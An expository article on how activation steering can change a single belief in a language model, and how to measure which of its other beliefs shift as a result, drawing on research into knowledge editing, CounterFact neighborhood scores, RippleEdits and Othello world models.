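# Checking whether steering one belief of a language model also changes its other beliefs

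## What it means to steer one belief

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering its internal numerical state while it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector. Researchers have used it to make models less sycophantic or less prone to refusing harmless requests, and it can also make a model treat a particular statement as true or false. Anyone who steers a model toward "The Louvre is in Rome" then has to check which of its other beliefs have changed. Because Rome is in Italy, the model should now also say that the Louvre is in Italy. Its answers about the location of the Eiffel Tower and the boiling point of water should stay the same.

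### From text to probabilities

A language model first splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. In a transformer, the design of most current models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, has 48 layers. In each layer, an attention module moves information between token positions, so the vector at the word "in" can come to encode that the sentence is about the Louvre. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, then transforms the result and often retrieves factual knowledge.

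Neither component overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the step in a form that simplifies to

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the vector at some position after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the attention module's contribution and m_ℓ the MLP's. These vectors are the model's activations, and the running sum goes by the name of the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into one score per token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The additive design is what makes steering easy. A researcher can add one more term to the sum, and the later layers will process it along with everything else.

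### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the model's activations. To build one for truth, researchers run many labeled true and false statements through the model, record the activations at one layer, and fit a linear rule that separates the two groups. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from that layer, but not that the model's later layers use it.

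A steering vector can come from the same recordings. The commonest recipe, difference of means, subtracts one average activation from another:

v = mean(h | statement true) − mean(h | statement false)

Averaging cancels out whatever varies from example to example, such as topic and length, and keeps what differs systematically between the groups, including differences nobody intended. If a researcher contrasts texts that place the Louvre in Rome with texts that place it in Paris, the resulting vector may represent "Rome rather than Paris" much more than anything about the Louvre.

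Steering then replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. The other choices are the layer and the token positions at which to add the vector, which Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, write into the formula as indices on h. Contrastive Activation Addition, a widely used difference-of-means method, adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes it. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, used a single position. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct stories in which a character either sees or misses an object being moved, and took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story at the final token after layer 41. Adding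 four times that difference to stories where the character had seen the move shifted the later attention heads from the object's current location toward its old one. This experiment illustrates the method clearly, but the beliefs were the characters', so it isn't evidence about what the model itself takes to be true. They chose the multiplier of 4 after testing a range of values, as a compromise between redirecting the answer and keeping the output stable. The effect of a multiplier also depends on the length of v, so adding 4 times a short vector can change the activations less than adding 1 times a long one.

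### Measuring a belief

Checking a steering intervention does not require settling whether language models have beliefs in the sense that people do. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) uses a minimal notion of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that one may as well speak of a raccoon's beliefs if doing so predicts what the raccoon will do. On that view, a belief should show up consistently across paraphrases and in the conclusions that follow from it. The small models of 2021 did poorly by this standard, with paraphrase consistency under 70 percent.

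More recent models do much better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of which was deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, a degree of belief, from a model's answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the model's answers to others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. So "belief" here can mean the probability a model gives a proposition (a claim that is true or false, however worded), provided that the probability stays consistent across wordings and uses. A single answer to one prompt is a noisy measurement of that probability.

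The usual unit for such a measurement is the log-odds of two competing answers:

L = ln( p(Rome) / p(Paris) )

Softmax divides every token's score by the same total, so that total cancels and L equals the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". The table shows an example with invented numbers.

| Prompt (invented numbers) | p(Paris), p(Rome) before | p(Paris), p(Rome) after | L before | L after | Shift |
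|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Louvre is in… | 0.90, 0.02 | 0.20, 0.60 | −3.8 | +1.1 | +4.9 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in… | 0.98, 0.001 | 0.86, 0.10 | −6.9 | −2.2 | +4.7 |

Steering changed the model's answer on the Louvre prompt but not on the Eiffel Tower prompt, where the answer is still Paris. However, the log-odds shifted almost as much on the Eiffel Tower prompt. The answer stayed the same only because the model initially gave Paris higher odds there than on the Louvre prompt. A test that only counted changed answers would miss this side effect. Comparing shifts in log-odds reveals it, because they don't depend on the starting point in the way that changes in raw probability do.

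However, L doesn't change when both answers lose probability in the same proportion. Suppose a larger dose left the Louvre prompt at 0.09 for Paris and 0.002 for Rome, with the remaining nine tenths of the probability scattered over irrelevant tokens. L would still be −3.8. Anyone who reports log-odds should therefore also report the two answers' total probability.

Log-odds also have a simple relation to dose. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about whether they would say things typical of a given persona, and steered them toward or away from it. They propose that each unit of dose adds a constant amount to the log-odds, whatever the input, so probability plotted against dose forms an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. With an added term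 for the number of examples in the prompt, their formula predicted held-out behavior with a correlation of 0.98. However, they fitted it to averages over many prompts, so it could miss large differences between individual inputs. It also holds only within a range of doses, and steering usually worked at only one layer or a few. If a "Rome rather than Paris" vector behaved this way, the log-odds would shift by roughly the same amount for every landmark, and mistakes would be visible only where the model had been less certain to begin with, as in the table.

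### Steering compared with editing the weights

An older way to change a single fact in a model is to edit its weights, the stored numbers that determine how each layer computes its update. ROME, an editing method from 2022, locates the MLP that contributes most to recalling the fact and adds a small correction to one of its weight matrices. The change affects every later conversation until someone restores the old weights. A steering vector acts only while the software is adding it, although any text the model wrote under steering remains in the conversation and can keep influencing the model. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) therefore recommends changing weights when the new behavior should be global and lasting, and steering when it should be temporary or depend on context.

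Steering can affect more unrelated prompts than a ROME edit does, so calling it "local" and "temporary" can mislead. ROME's correction is a rank-one matrix, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to how well the incoming activation matches a stored pattern. If the pattern fits the Louvre and little else, a prompt about Chile is almost unaffected, though whether the pattern is that selective has to be tested. The steering formula h + αv has no such scaling, so it adds the same vector for prompts about Chile and the Louvre unless a separate rule, called a gate, decides when to apply it. Ostermann and colleagues also warn that steering along one direction may disturb other concepts, because a model's activations often encode several concepts in overlapping directions.

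### Why moving the target is not enough

Even a good probe may not find the direction in which the model keeps its belief. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the model's activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They ranked the features once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though that is well above chance.

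Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped up to 27 percent of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing an equal number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower on held-out statements, at about 12 percent against 8.5, so probe-only features may have a weak effect rather than none. The experiment used only one model, which was instructed to answer deceptively, but it shows that a direction can predict truth very well even when most of the features it picks up have little influence on what the model says.

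Steering goes further than probing because it changes the model's activations. If adding v changes the answer, something downstream responded to v, but what responded need not be a belief. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) demonstrates the difference between changing a model's answer and changing what it computes from. The researchers first trained models to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then edited the internal record of that state partway through. In two versions of the task, the models applied the next move to the edited state in 80 and 91 percent of cases, compared with about 2 percent for control edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the upcoming move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had altered something the models computed from.

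Ordinary steering gave a different result. Shih and colleagues took vectors built from average activations, one that made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and one that made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. Both vectors worked, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's own activations with and without the task. When the researchers shrank them to that natural size, the effect almost disappeared. When they swapped the output labels, the unsteered models adapted, but the steering effect did not reverse, so part of it was a push toward a particular word, regardless of which answer was right. These results show that steering can work this way, but not how often, because they cover tasks rather than factual beliefs, with one layer and one strongly steerable task per model. A model that says "Rome" after steering may have changed its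 belief about where the Louvre is, or it may only have become more likely to say "Rome".

Goyal and Daumé distinguish efficacy, whether an intervention changes its target, from specificity, whether it changes only that target. They steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. The models complied more often and largely kept both their general abilities and their refusals of plainly harmful requests, so the steering succeeded by the usual standards. But the models also became substantially easier to jailbreak, meaning that prompts designed to get around their safety training worked more often. Measuring only compliance with harmless requests would not have revealed this.

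### Four readings of one shift

The invented shift of +4.9 for the Louvre could come about in four quite different ways.

Steering one belief could mean making a targeted change. For example, a model steered to believe that the Louvre is in Rome would place it there however the question is worded, and would use the new location when answering other questions, such as which country's trains to take to get there. Entailed propositions, which should change because they follow from the target, would also change. Neighbors, which resemble the target but do not depend on it, would stay the same. The prompts that test whether neighbors change come from research on weight editing. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) calls the effect of steering on its own target the self-effect, and calls its effects on everything else cross-effects, or side effects. These terms are too coarse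 for beliefs, because some cross-effects are required. If a model moved the Louvre to Rome but kept it in France, the side effect would be very small, but the model's beliefs would be inconsistent.

The change could also have spread to related beliefs that the steered belief gives the model no reason to change. For example, the model might also become more likely to place the Musée d'Orsay in Rome, while its answers about chemistry stay the same. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports a case in which steering a model toward "sadness" in a story also altered its belief about "anger". We would expect this kind of spread if the model represents related propositions along shared directions.

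An answer bias makes a model more likely to give one answer whatever the question. For example, the model becomes more likely to answer "Rome" when asked for Mozart's birthplace or the capital of Peru. In a true-or-false format, the bias may be toward the word "true". Testing the statement "The Louvre is in Paris" reveals this bias, because a model that now believes the Louvre is in Rome should call the statement false, while a model biased toward "true" will say the Louvre is in Paris and also that it is in Rome.

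Finally, the vector may have damaged the model's processing. This general disruption changes many outputs without favoring any particular proposition. Confident answers become less confident, probability shifts to irrelevant tokens, and arithmetic gets worse. The disruption can still raise the probability of Rome, because an answer that starts at 2 percent has more room to rise than to fall. Careful researchers therefore compare v with random vectors of the same length.

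Real interventions can mix these, and the mixture may well change with the steering strength α. A vector that mainly changes the model's belief about the Louvre at α = 1 could also change its beliefs about many other places in Paris at α = 3, and make it produce gibberish at α = 10. A measurement of the vector's specificity therefore applies only to the strength tested.

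## Which beliefs should change with the target and which should not

At any steering strength, a change in another belief is an error only if that belief should have stayed the same. Suppose a model steered toward "The Louvre is in Rome" now also places the Mona Lisa in Italy. It may have combined its new belief about the museum with its old belief that the painting hangs there, or the steering vector may have pushed a second French attraction toward Italy. The measured shift could be the same in both cases. Researchers therefore have to decide which beliefs should change before they look at the results, because almost any change is easy to justify afterwards.

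### Five classes and a battery for the Louvre

Paraphrases restate the target proposition, so their probability should change with it. Entailed propositions rarely follow from the target alone. If the target is "The Louvre is in Rome", then "The Louvre is in Italy" follows only if the model also believes that Rome is in Italy. "The Louvre is not in Paris" follows only if the model assumes that the museum has a single location, but museums in Lens and Abu Dhabi also carry the Louvre's name. A model could accept the target by inferring that the Louvre has a branch in Rome, so it is safer to ask about the main building.

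Beliefs in the other three classes should stay the same. The first class is other facts about the same subject, here facts about the Louvre that don't depend on where it is. The second is facts of the same kind about other subjects, here the locations of other things. Both of these classes are neighbors of the target. The third is unrelated facts, which share neither the subject nor the relation with the target.

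| Class | Items for the target "The Louvre is in Rome" | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | The Musée du Louvre stands in Rome. Rome is the city where tourists visit the Louvre. | Both become about as probable as the target |
| Entailed propositions | The Louvre is in Italy. The Louvre's main building is in France. People on the street outside the Louvre mostly speak Italian. | The first and third become probable, the second improbable |
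| Other facts about the same subject | The Louvre is an art museum. I. M. Pei designed the Louvre's glass pyramid. | No change |
| Facts of the same kind about other subjects | The Musée d'Orsay is in Paris. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The British Museum is in London. | No change |
| Unrelated facts | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. Seven times eight is 56. | No change |

Sorting items by their grammatical subject would misplace several harder cases. The river nearest to the Louvre and the architect of its pyramid are both facts about the Louvre, but only the river depends on the museum's location. If the model is steered to believe that the Louvre is in Rome, "The nearest river to the Louvre is the Seine" should become improbable, because the Seine flows nowhere near Rome. The Tiber is the likely replacement, but the target doesn't say where in Rome the museum stands, and the Aniene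 also runs through the city. A fair score therefore requires the Seine's probability to fall and treats a rise in the Tiber's as a bonus. The currency of the entrance fee also depends on the location, but it should stay the same because France and Italy both use the euro.

If the Louvre is in Italy and the Mona Lisa hangs in the Louvre, then the Mona Lisa is in Italy. So although the painting is a different subject, its country belongs with the entailed propositions rather than the neighbors for any model that still believes, after steering, that the painting hangs in the Louvre. A model asked for "the country of the Mona Lisa" might well answer Italy without any steering, because Leonardo was Italian. Asking "In which country can visitors see the Mona Lisa?" avoids this problem.

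If the target belief is that the Louvre is in Rome, the model should no longer name it as the most visited museum in Paris. The new answer is whichever museum comes next, usually the Musée d'Orsay, but the model needs to know something about visitor numbers to work that out. I would therefore score only whether the model stops answering "the Louvre". I would leave out the question of whether the Louvre is still the most visited museum in the world, because that depends on how many visitors would follow it to Rome.

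### Testing entailed and neutral pairs

Hase and colleagues used a similar sorting in 2021. They added entailed statements and related but logically independent ones to the measures used in earlier work on weight editing. If the target is "A viper is a vertebrate", then "Vipers are vertebrates" is a paraphrase, "A viper has a brain" is entailed, "A viper is venomous" is what they call local neutral, and "Chile is a country" is random. They had no separate class for facts of the same kind about other subjects.

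They first tested whether a model's beliefs were consistent with one another before any editing. They trained RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters, to classify statements as true or false, using a dataset that pairs each fact with a claim whose truth value follows from it. When the model classified the fact correctly, it also classified the entailed claim correctly 85.6 percent of the time. They then tested the reverse inference. For example, a model that classifies "vipers have brains" as false should also classify "vipers are vertebrates" as false. The model was consistent in this direction only 16.5 percent of the time. So most of the 85.6 percent probably came from knowing both facts separately, or from the model's tendency to answer "true" too often, rather than from inferring one from the other. Steering will probably face the same difficulty. If a model never connected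 two propositions, steering one will not change the other, and the cause may be the model rather than the steering vector.

For neutral pairs, they took two questions about the same person, such as which award the chemist Mary Good received and where she studied. They edited a slightly larger model, BART-base, to correct its answer to one question and checked whether its answer to the other stayed the same. Their own editing method corrected 88 percent of the targets and 81 percent of the paraphrases. But only 48 percent of the answers to the paired questions stayed the same, compared with 64 percent for random questions.

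Those retention rates are very low, but the model had answered only about 10 percent of such questions correctly before the edit, and wrong answers change more easily. On another dataset, about 96 percent of correct answers survived an edit, compared with 75 percent of incorrect ones. The 16-point gap between paired and random questions is more useful, because it suggests that a test built only from random facts will make an intervention look more specific than it is. The pairs aren't perfectly neutral either, because the ten relations include both place of death and place of burial, and learning one is evidence about the other.

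The beliefs that change together in a small model are a poor guide to which beliefs should change together. Hase and colleagues took 10,444 factual claims, flipped the model's answer to each in turn, and recorded which other answers changed. Every claim was connected to at least one other, and for 5 percent of the claims, a single flip turned at least 211 correct answers into wrong ones. The researchers inspected these connections and could see no reason for them.

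### Composition, aliases and relation specificity

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) works out the entailed class in much more detail. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, represents each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Louvre, city, Rome). An edit replaces or adds an object, and the test questions cover facts within two steps of the edit. In the paper's running example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

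Compositionality I covers facts that follow from the new object. The profession of Prince's sibling should become the new sibling's profession, just as the country of the Louvre's city should become Italy. Compositionality II covers facts that reach the edited fact from a different subject. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the sibling of that label's founder should change as well. The Mona Lisa question has this form because answering it requires going from the painting to the museum, then to the city and the country. Subject aliasing covers other names for the subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson or the Musée du Louvre. Relation specificity covers facts about the subject that don't depend on the edited relation. These should stay the same, so Prince's mother is still his mother, and Pei still designed the pyramid.

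Two further categories cover logical rules and lists. Under the first, a model that comes to believe Prince has a new sibling should also believe that Prince is that person's sibling. Under the second, it should still believe that Tyka Nelson is Prince's sister.

For each of 54 relations, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand the other relations that should change with it. If a person's mother changes, for example, so should their siblings, aunts and uncles. Relations left off the list could then supply questions for relation specificity, whose answers should stay the same. These lists make it possible to generate around 19 to 27 questions for each of 4,000 edits, but if a list omits a relation, a correct revision counts as an error. If "nearest river" were missing from the list for "city", a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome would lose points for answering that the nearest river is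 the Tiber. The researchers checked 200 questions and found all of them sound, meaning that each relation suited the type of thing it was applied to, so no question asked for the capital of a person. This check doesn't show whether every expected answer was right.

One of their precautions applies directly to steering. They kept a question only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit, and they scored only edits that had succeeded. If a model never knew that Rome is in Italy, its failure on the Italy test is not evidence about the effects of the edit.

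The categories differed greatly in difficulty, which a single average over aliases and logical rules would hide. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8 percent across several weight-editing methods and models, and a baseline that only stated the new fact in the prompt. On logical rules, the editing method ROME scored 53.8 percent on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, when the edits concerned randomly chosen entities, but 5.5 percent when they concerned popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular entities have more facts attached to them, so more has to change. The Louvre is very popular, which makes it a demanding target.

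RippleEdits leaves tests of other subjects to earlier benchmarks such as CounterFact, whose edits include moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome. RippleEdits also has no questions about distant facts, such as Poland's population after an edit to the capital of France. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. Work on steering has since reused parts of the RippleEdits scheme. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) evaluates activation steering with the tests for aliasing, relation specificity and both kinds of composition. *SAKE* (2025) prompts GPT-4 to write paraphrases and logical implications of each edit, which help define the steering.

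### Othello, where the right answer is known

In the board game Othello, the rules determine exactly what should change. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is, so if one disc is flipped, we can compute which moves become legal, which become illegal and which stay the same.

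Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model learned to predict a legal next move almost always. Its training data contained only lists of moves, but probes could read the state of each square from its activations. The researchers then picked a square and adjusted the activations, from a middle layer onward, until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

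Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated the test with a method much closer to ordinary steering, adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations at each layer. This worked once they labeled squares "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, instead of black or white. Linear probes for the colors were about 75 percent accurate, while probes for "mine" and "yours" were over 99 percent accurate. A researcher's description of a target may thus differ from the one the model uses.

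| Intervention | Test positions | Mean errors with intervention | Mean errors without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, gradient adjustment | 1,000 reachable in legal play | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Li and colleagues, gradient adjustment | 1,000 unreachable in legal play | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Nanda and colleagues, vector addition, flipping a disc | 1,000 | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Nanda and colleagues, vector addition, erasing a disc | 1,000 | 0.02 | 2.73 |

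These error counts include each mistake twice, because the model's list and the correct list have the same length, so every illegal move on the model's list displaces a legal one. An average of 0.12 therefore means about one wrong move in 17 positions, and the model's list was entirely correct in at least 94 percent of them. So an intervention on activations can change one belief and the beliefs that follow from it while leaving nearly everything else intact, at least in a small model of a simple game.

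The score has two problems that a test battery about the Louvre can avoid. It adds together moves that should have changed but didn't and moves that shouldn't have changed but did, although only the second kind is an off-target shift. It also misses any change to another square that doesn't affect a legal move.

The correct answer is unique because the researchers flipped one disc, held the other 63 squares fixed, and ignored how the disc came to be there. In a real game, a disc of the other color would usually mean that earlier moves had been different, so other discs would differ too. The unreachable boards have no possible history.

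### Is there a correct revision for ordinary facts?

"Hold everything else fixed" has no single meaning for the Louvre. This is the core of Hase, Hofweber and colleagues' objection, in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), to treating edits to a model's beliefs as right or wrong. When new information contradicts old beliefs, something must be given up, and logic alone doesn't determine what. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both something else. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be many possible addresses and little reason to prefer one.

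Another difficulty in the paper is that the correct revision depends on the model's background beliefs, since two rational agents with different background beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without a source or a conversation that would help to interpret it. The Louvre target has the same problem. It could mean that Italy bought the museum last year and moved it, or that the museum has always stood in Rome, in which case beliefs about the French kings who lived there should change too. Many connections between beliefs are also only probable. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but even experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

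I think the objection rules out a complete list of correct answers, but some items still have one. Suppose the target belief is that the Louvre is in Rome. This could mean that the museum moved there last year or that it has always been there. On either reading, the Louvre is now in Italy, seven times eight is 56, and the British Museum is in London. The two readings give different answers about the Louvre's history, visitors and collection. A researcher can test only the items on which the readings agree, or include the others by choosing one reading in advance.

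Some evidence suggests that people who build such tests can usually sort the facts that should change with an edit from those that should not. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, generated facts of both kinds. For instance, an edit that changes the US president should also change the First Lady but not the capital. A language model then judged a sample of these assignments for 200 edits from each of three datasets. It accepted 92.8 percent of the facts that should change and 95.4 percent of those that should stay the same, and found contradictory requirements in 2.9 percent of the groups. The judge could see the original assignment, which may have inflated its agreement, and rules that generate clear cases provide little information about unclear ones. Still, the figures suggest that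 the sorting is not entirely arbitrary.

In 2024, Hase and colleagues also built a test in which the correct answer is known exactly even for consequences that are only probable. They trained a small transformer on a generated corpus about a partly invented world, where, for example, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation. A Bayesian model of the same data gave the correct probabilities before and after each edit. In one case, changing where a woman had studied should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician.

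After weight edits, the language model gave the new target answer essentially every time, and its accuracy on other subjects fell by at most one percentage point. But when the edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question about the same subject, the model was right only 1 percent of the time. A test made up of other subjects and unrelated facts would have rated these edits as almost perfectly specific. The model had only 83 million parameters and weak logical abilities, so the 1 percent may not carry over to larger models, but stable answers about other subjects don't show that an edit has changed a belief along with its consequences.

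Contested items need not go to waste, because one can test whether the model's answers fit together without saying which answer is right. If the Mona Lisa is in the Louvre and the Louvre is in Italy, then the Mona Lisa is in Italy. Probability theory therefore requires

P(Mona Lisa in Italy) ≥ P(Mona Lisa in the Louvre) + P(Louvre in Italy) − 1

If a steered model gives a probability of 0.95 to the Mona Lisa being in the Louvre and 0.90 to the Louvre being in Italy, it should give at least 0.85 to the Mona Lisa being in Italy. It may instead continue to believe that the painting is in France, but then it must lower its probability that the painting hangs in the Louvre. A model that does neither is incoherent on any reading of the target. Unsteered models break such rules too. In the 2024 experiment, the sum of the probabilities of a statement and its negation differed from 1 by an average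 of 0.22 before editing and 0.23 afterwards, so only the increase in incoherence, if any, can be attributed to the intervention.

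## Neighborhood tests and how to use them on steering

A coherence check doesn't require known correct answers, but many of the beliefs that steering should leave unchanged have them. For example, changing a model's belief about where the Louvre is should not change its belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Researchers who edit weights have a standard test for such beliefs, built on the CounterFact dataset, and *SAKE* has already used it to score a constant added vector. The test misses a lot even for weight edits, and it needs several changes to work for steering.

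### How CounterFact builds and scores its neighbors

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the CounterFact dataset and the editing method ROME. Each of CounterFact's 21,919 records contains a true fact, a false answer to replace the true one, two paraphrases and ten neighborhood prompts. To find neighbors, the researchers searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects with the same relation and the same original answer. If an edit changes a model's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the neighbors are other things in Paris, such as the Champs-Élysées and the Louvre.

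CounterFact tests close neighbors, such as other things in Paris, because a model is expected to represent them similarly, which would make them the facts most likely to change when one of them is edited. The results support this. An older test, zsRE, checks one randomly chosen fact per edit. On that test, fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on the new facts lowered accuracy only from 24.2 to 23.2 percent. On CounterFact's neighbors, fine-tuning lowered the score from 78.1 to 40.4 percent.

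CounterFact scores each neighbor prompt by comparing the original answer with the new one after the edit. For the Louvre, the Neighborhood Score (NS) and Neighborhood Magnitude (NM) are:

NS = share of neighbor prompts on which p(Paris) > p(Rome)

NM = average of p(Paris) − p(Rome) over the neighbor prompts

On the edited prompt and its paraphrases, success means the reverse, p(Rome) > p(Paris). The shares of successes there are the efficacy score (ES) and the paraphrase score (PS). Meng and colleagues combine the three shares in a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply:

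S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS)

Fine-tuning GPT-J gave 100 percent efficacy, 96.6 percent on paraphrases and 10.3 percent on neighbors. The ordinary average of those numbers is 69, but S is only 25.5. ROME reached an S of 91.5. GPT-J without any edit gets 23.6, because it scores well on neighbors but poorly on the target. S therefore barely separates an unedited model from one that fails on nine tenths of the neighbors, so the three separate scores are more informative than S.

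NS has a worse problem, which an example with just three neighbors can show. The Eiffel Tower's numbers come from the earlier invented example, where steering shifted the Louvre's own number by 4.9.

| Neighbor prompt (invented numbers) | p(Paris), p(Rome) before | p(Paris), p(Rome) after | Difference before | Difference after | Log-odds shift toward Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in… | 0.98, 0.001 | 0.86, 0.10 | 0.979 | 0.76 | +4.7 |
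| The Musée d'Orsay is in… | 0.90, 0.005 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.895 | 0.20 | +4.7 |
| The Musée Rodin is in… | 0.80, 0.01 | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.05 | +4.3 |

Paris is more probable than Rome on all three prompts before and after steering, so NS = 3/3 = 1.00 each time. But NM falls from (0.979 + 0.895 + 0.79)/3 = 0.89 to (0.76 + 0.20 + 0.05)/3 = 0.34. The average log-odds shift is 4.6, so the vector moved the neighbors 93 percent as far as its target.

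If the log-odds kept rising in proportion to dose, a 5 percent larger dose would make the model place the Musée Rodin in Rome, lowering NS from 1.00 to 0.67. A 15 percent larger dose would make it place the Musée d'Orsay there too, lowering NS to 0.33. Only the vector's size would have changed.

NM shows the damage here if the researcher also reports its value before steering, since an NM of 0.34 looks respectable on its own. In practice, NM values are much smaller because the models spread their probability over many possible next words. For unedited GPT-J, NM is only about 0.07. At that scale, the probability of Rome could rise from 0.0002 to 0.01 while that of Paris stayed at 0.02. NM would then fall by just 0.01, although the odds in favor of Paris would drop from 100:1 to 2:1.

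### Loud facts

The main warning about these tests is that they can miss an edit's side effects. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to make a small GPT-2 model place the Louvre in Rome. If a text had already mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", a problem they call "loud facts". The edit also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". CounterFact's neighborhood prompts would miss the first effect because they never mention the Louvre, and the second because the scoring looks only at Paris and Rome.

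Their remedy, CounterFact+, places the edited statement before every neighbor prompt. For example, one edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, so CounterFact+ puts "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" before neighbor prompts such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". The researchers ran both versions of the test on ROME, on MEMIT (which spreads a ROME-like change over several layers) and on fine-tuning with a limit on how far any weight may move.

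| Neighborhood Score | GPT-J, plain prompts | GPT-J, edited statement first | GPT-2 XL, plain prompts | GPT-2 XL, edited statement first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Limited fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Adding the edited statement before the prompt lowers ROME's score on GPT-J from 0.79 to 0.33, but it also lowers the unedited model's score (top row) from 0.83 to 0.63, so the added sentence alone causes some of the drop. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest the cause is recency bias, a tendency to repeat an answer that has just appeared in the text. The edited and unedited models therefore need to be compared on identical prompts. They differ by 0.04 on plain prompts and by 0.30 with the edited statement in front, so the edit doesn't account for ROME's whole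 drop of 0.46.

Limited fine-tuning never beats ROME on plain prompts, but it does best of the three methods on the new CounterFact+ prompts. This may be partly because its edits are weaker. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, they carried over to only 48 percent of paraphrases, compared with 99 percent for ROME.

To catch words like "Vatican", Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues compare the whole next-token distribution. Write P(w) for the probability that the unedited model gives token w, and P*(w) for the edited model's. The neighborhood KL divergence is

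NKL = Σ P(w) ln( P(w) / P*(w) )

summed over the vocabulary and averaged over the neighbor prompts. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If "Vatican" gains probability, the tokens that the unedited model favored must lose some, and the sum grows. Because both models see the same prompt, the baseline is part of the measure. On GPT-J, putting the edited statement first raised NKL about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only by a factor of 1.6 for limited fine-tuning.

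Only those ratios are usable, because the published values, around 0.00001, are too small to be the sum in the formula. With the edited statement in front, NM was 0.11 for the unedited model and −0.12 for ROME, and a gap of that size requires an average divergence of at least 0.026. Perhaps the code averaged over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of summing. Anyone comparing KL values between papers should first check whether each paper summed or averaged.

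### What later work found

Loud facts also appear in newer models and in other research groups' work. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) adopted the added statement within weeks, and *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on newer and larger models. Llama 3 8B scored 64 percent unedited, 52 percent after a ROME edit and 31 percent after a MEMIT edit. GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, fell from 58 percent to 9 percent under ROME, so size alone does not prevent the problem.

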